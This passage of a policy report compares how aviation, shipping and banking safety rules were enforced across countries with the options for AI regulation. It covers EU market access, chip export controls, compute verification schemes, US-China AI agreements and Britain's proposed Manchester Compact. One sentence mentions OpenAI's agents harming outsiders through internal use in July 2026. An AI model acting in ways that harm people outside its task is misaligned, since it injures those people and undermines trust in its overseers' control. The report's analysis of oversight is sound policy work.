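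The convention has no enforcement body of its own, so countries that control access to valuable airports enforce it. In 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, the FAA began checking whether other countries supervised their airlines properly. It examines the foreign regulator rather than every foreign plane, looking at whether the country has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and records of what they found.

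If a country fails the US aviation safety assessment, its airlines cannot add flights to the United States. When Mexico failed in May 2021, its airlines could keep their existing American routes, but American partners could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights as their own. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023. The European Union can go further and ban airlines. It banned every Indonesian airline in 2007, after a series of crashes, and did not clear the last of them until 2018.

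### Ships under lenient flags

Shipowners could avoid strict safety rules by registering their ships abroad, because a ship is subject to the rules of the country where it is registered. For much of the twentieth century, owners could register in Panama or Liberia, pay low fees and face little inspection. A government that set strict rules for its own fleet would lose ships to these registries, so the competitive cost of safety fell on countries as well as companies.

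In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. France had no say over how Liberia supervised its ships, but it controlled its own ports. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed that each would inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports. Inspectors can check a ship's certificates, hull, lifeboats and crew, and detain the ship until the owner fixes any serious fault. Under the main shipping conventions, ports must not give more favourable treatment to ships from countries that never signed, so an owner gains no advantage at those ports by registering a ship in a country outside the treaties.

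The ports had to act together because they compete. If Rotterdam had inspected strictly and Antwerp had not, careless owners could have unloaded in Antwerp. Publishing the inspection results also put pressure on the registries, since ships under flags with poor records are inspected more often and lose time in port. Liberia has since spent years on the European list of flags with good records.

Port inspections do not always prevent accidents, and they have little effect on owners who do not need to enter strict ports. Inspectors had boarded the ageing tanker *Erika* several times before it broke in two off Brittany in December 1999. Since 2022, a "shadow fleet" of old tankers has carried Russian oil under obscure or false flags, mostly to buyers whose ports let the ships in.

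### Bank capital and the Basel accord

The 1988 Basel accord on bank capital most closely resembles the AI developers' request, because equalising competition was one of its aims. Capital is the money that a bank's shareholders would lose before its depositors lost anything. More capital makes a bank safer but its loans more expensive.

Suppose a bank's shareholders expect a 15% return and its depositors accept 5%. A $100 loan funded with $8 of capital and $92 of deposits costs the bank $5.80 a year. A rival that funds the same loan with $3 of capital and $97 of deposits pays $5.30, so it can charge the borrower less. In the 1980s American and British banks complained that Japanese banks were undercutting them in this way.

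In 1983, after a debt crisis in Latin America, Congress told American regulators to strengthen their banks' capital and to press other countries to do the same. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint standard. Foreign banks that wanted to operate in New York and London could expect to face it too, which gave other governments a reason to negotiate. The final accord required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. A loan to a company counted in full and a home mortgage counted at half, so a bank needed $8 of capital for a $100 company loan and $4 for a $100 mortgage.

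More than 100 countries eventually adopted versions of the accord, although it was not a treaty. Supervisors could calculate the ratio from a bank's accounts, and a bank that fell short risked losing access to the main financial centres.

The 1988 Basel accord was less successful at making competition equal. Japanese negotiators won the right for banks to count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares as capital, which was worth a great deal while Tokyo's stock market was booming. In *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996), John Wagster found that shareholders of Japanese banks gained about 32% from the events leading to the accord, which suggests that investors did not expect the banks to lose their advantage. Banks everywhere also learned to move risk into assets that the formula treated as safe. A shared numerical standard is easy to check, but firms will look for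 ways to meet it without becoming safer.

### What governments could refuse to AI developers

In all three industries, outsiders wanted something that a strict country controlled, such as a landing slot, a berth or a place in London's financial market. Inspectors also had something definite to examine. AI regulation can meet the first condition fairly well in some markets, but the second is harder to meet.

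The EU's AI Act already imposes conditions on any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A foreign developer must normally appoint a representative in the EU. Open-weight developers are exempt from some duties unless their models are among the most powerful. A Chinese company that sells such a model in Europe therefore has the same legal duties as OpenAI, and a developer gains little by moving its headquarters out of Europe.

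Rules are harder to enforce against a company that refuses to comply. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company said that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download its open models and run them outside the app. Governments could narrow this gap by forbidding cloud companies and large businesses from using models that had not passed the required tests. This would protect careful developers' sales to those customers, but it would do little to stop criminals from using private copies.

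A company can also withhold its products from a market rather than comply with its rules. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation. A Chinese developer whose customers are mostly in China could do the same and lose little. Governments also can't use market access to regulate a company that only uses a model internally, even though internal use can harm outsiders, as OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026.

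Recognising other countries' tests would spare companies duplicate work and make compliance cheaper, as it does in aviation. OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Such recognition equalises safeguards only if the other tests are as strict as the ones they replace. The FAA examines a foreign regulator before accepting its certificates, and an AI regulator would need to do the same.

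The United States already uses chips as another source of leverage. Bessent said the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was still the H200, one tier below the best. In mid-November the Commerce Department tightened the limits further and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, AsiaOne reported.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if looser controls let China buy three million H200s in 2026, its own factories would need until at least 2028 or 2029 to match that computing power. Purchases on that scale have not happened so far, and Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers.

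Export controls protect the American lead, so the United States can regulate its own developers with less risk of falling behind. But the controls slow foreign developers without making them more careful. A Chinese developer with half as many chips has no new duty to test its models, and may be more tempted to skip tests that use scarce computing power. The controls would work more like port inspections if the United States sold chips to companies that accepted checks on how they used them, much as Altman's proposed forum would trade access for compliance. The United States would then give up some of its lead, and American officials may not think the checks are worth that.

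### What inspectors could check

Large computing sites are hard to hide. A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing, since a training run and a chatbot serving millions of customers can look alike from outside.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot know how China uses computing power without something like a know-your-customer rule. Banks must already identify the people behind an account, and cloud companies would have to do the same for anyone who rents a large number of chips. This would help the United States track Chinese firms that rent American chips abroad, but not the use of Huawei chips in a state-owned data centre.

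Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to inspect training itself in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It would work as follows:

1. Governments keep track of who owns the most advanced chips, so that nobody can assemble a large secret stock.
2. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
3. The developer keeps a record of how it trained the model, including the data and settings.
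4. Inspectors take a sample of chips, compare the fingerprints with the record and rerun small parts of the training to see whether they get the same result.

Inspectors could in principle confirm that a company had kept to a limit on computing power without taking away a copy of its model. They would still need access to chips in other countries, and China and the United States would both be reluctant to grant it. The method also cannot show whether the model is safe.

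Counting chips will become less informative as methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years. A treaty that limited large training runs would have to keep lowering its threshold, and the smaller sites would be easier to conceal.

A pace limit based on computing power is therefore the AI rule most like the Basel ratio, because it is a number that somebody could check. Two countries would find it harder to verify that each other's companies had tested their models honestly or acted on the results. Each would need to trust the other's regulator or have inspectors inside the other's companies.

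### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. The table lists the AI-related outcomes of both meetings.

| Subject | Meeting | Where it was recorded |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | September | Written lists from both governments |
| A communication channel for AI incidents | September | Written lists from both governments |
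| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | November | An interview with Bessent |

The White House's wording, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), closely matches the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). One difference is that the White House wrote that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese list used only "AI".

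Neither list includes details of how the channel would work. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it or what each side would have to tell the other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

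The main news on AI in November came from an interview in which Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. Compliance would be very hard to check, because no foreign inspector can see whether an officer really considered a strike or just pressed a button. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two governments will draw up an action plan for their overall relationship.

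The leaders disagreed widely about AI companies. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Nothing they agreed to requires developers in either country to test a model, delay it or admit an inspector, so the competitive cost of safety between American and Chinese companies is unchanged. The incident channel could still be useful if it gave each government early evidence of dangers that its own developers had not yet encountered.

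### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that the group agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

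- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Incident reporting and independent checks are specific enough to become duties an inspector could verify. The other two are aims, and nobody yet knows how to test reliably whether an advanced model does what people want. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. That could help governments without their own evaluators, much as aviation audits show weak regulators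 what they lack.

Burnham has not said what would happen to a country that refused to sign or a developer that ignored the standards. G20 agreements are not legally binding. Britain could set an example by making access to its own market conditional on meeting the standards, though the government plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids burdening British developers alone, but it means Britain is asking other countries to accept standards it has not yet imposed at home. The United States and Britain, by contrast, agreed on a capital standard for their own banks before they persuaded other countries to adopt it.

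The G20's most recent position is discouraging for Burnham. In September all its members, including China and Russia, backed an American framework that favors existing regulators over new ones for AI, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that in the same week a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI, and singled out Anthropic. Chinese officials who share that suspicion may see a common safety standard as another way to protect the American lead.

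Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China to take part. The Basel accord began with two countries that controlled the markets every large bank wanted to enter. Britain has no comparable power over AI developers, but the United States controls the best chips, and both it and China have markets that developers want to enter.
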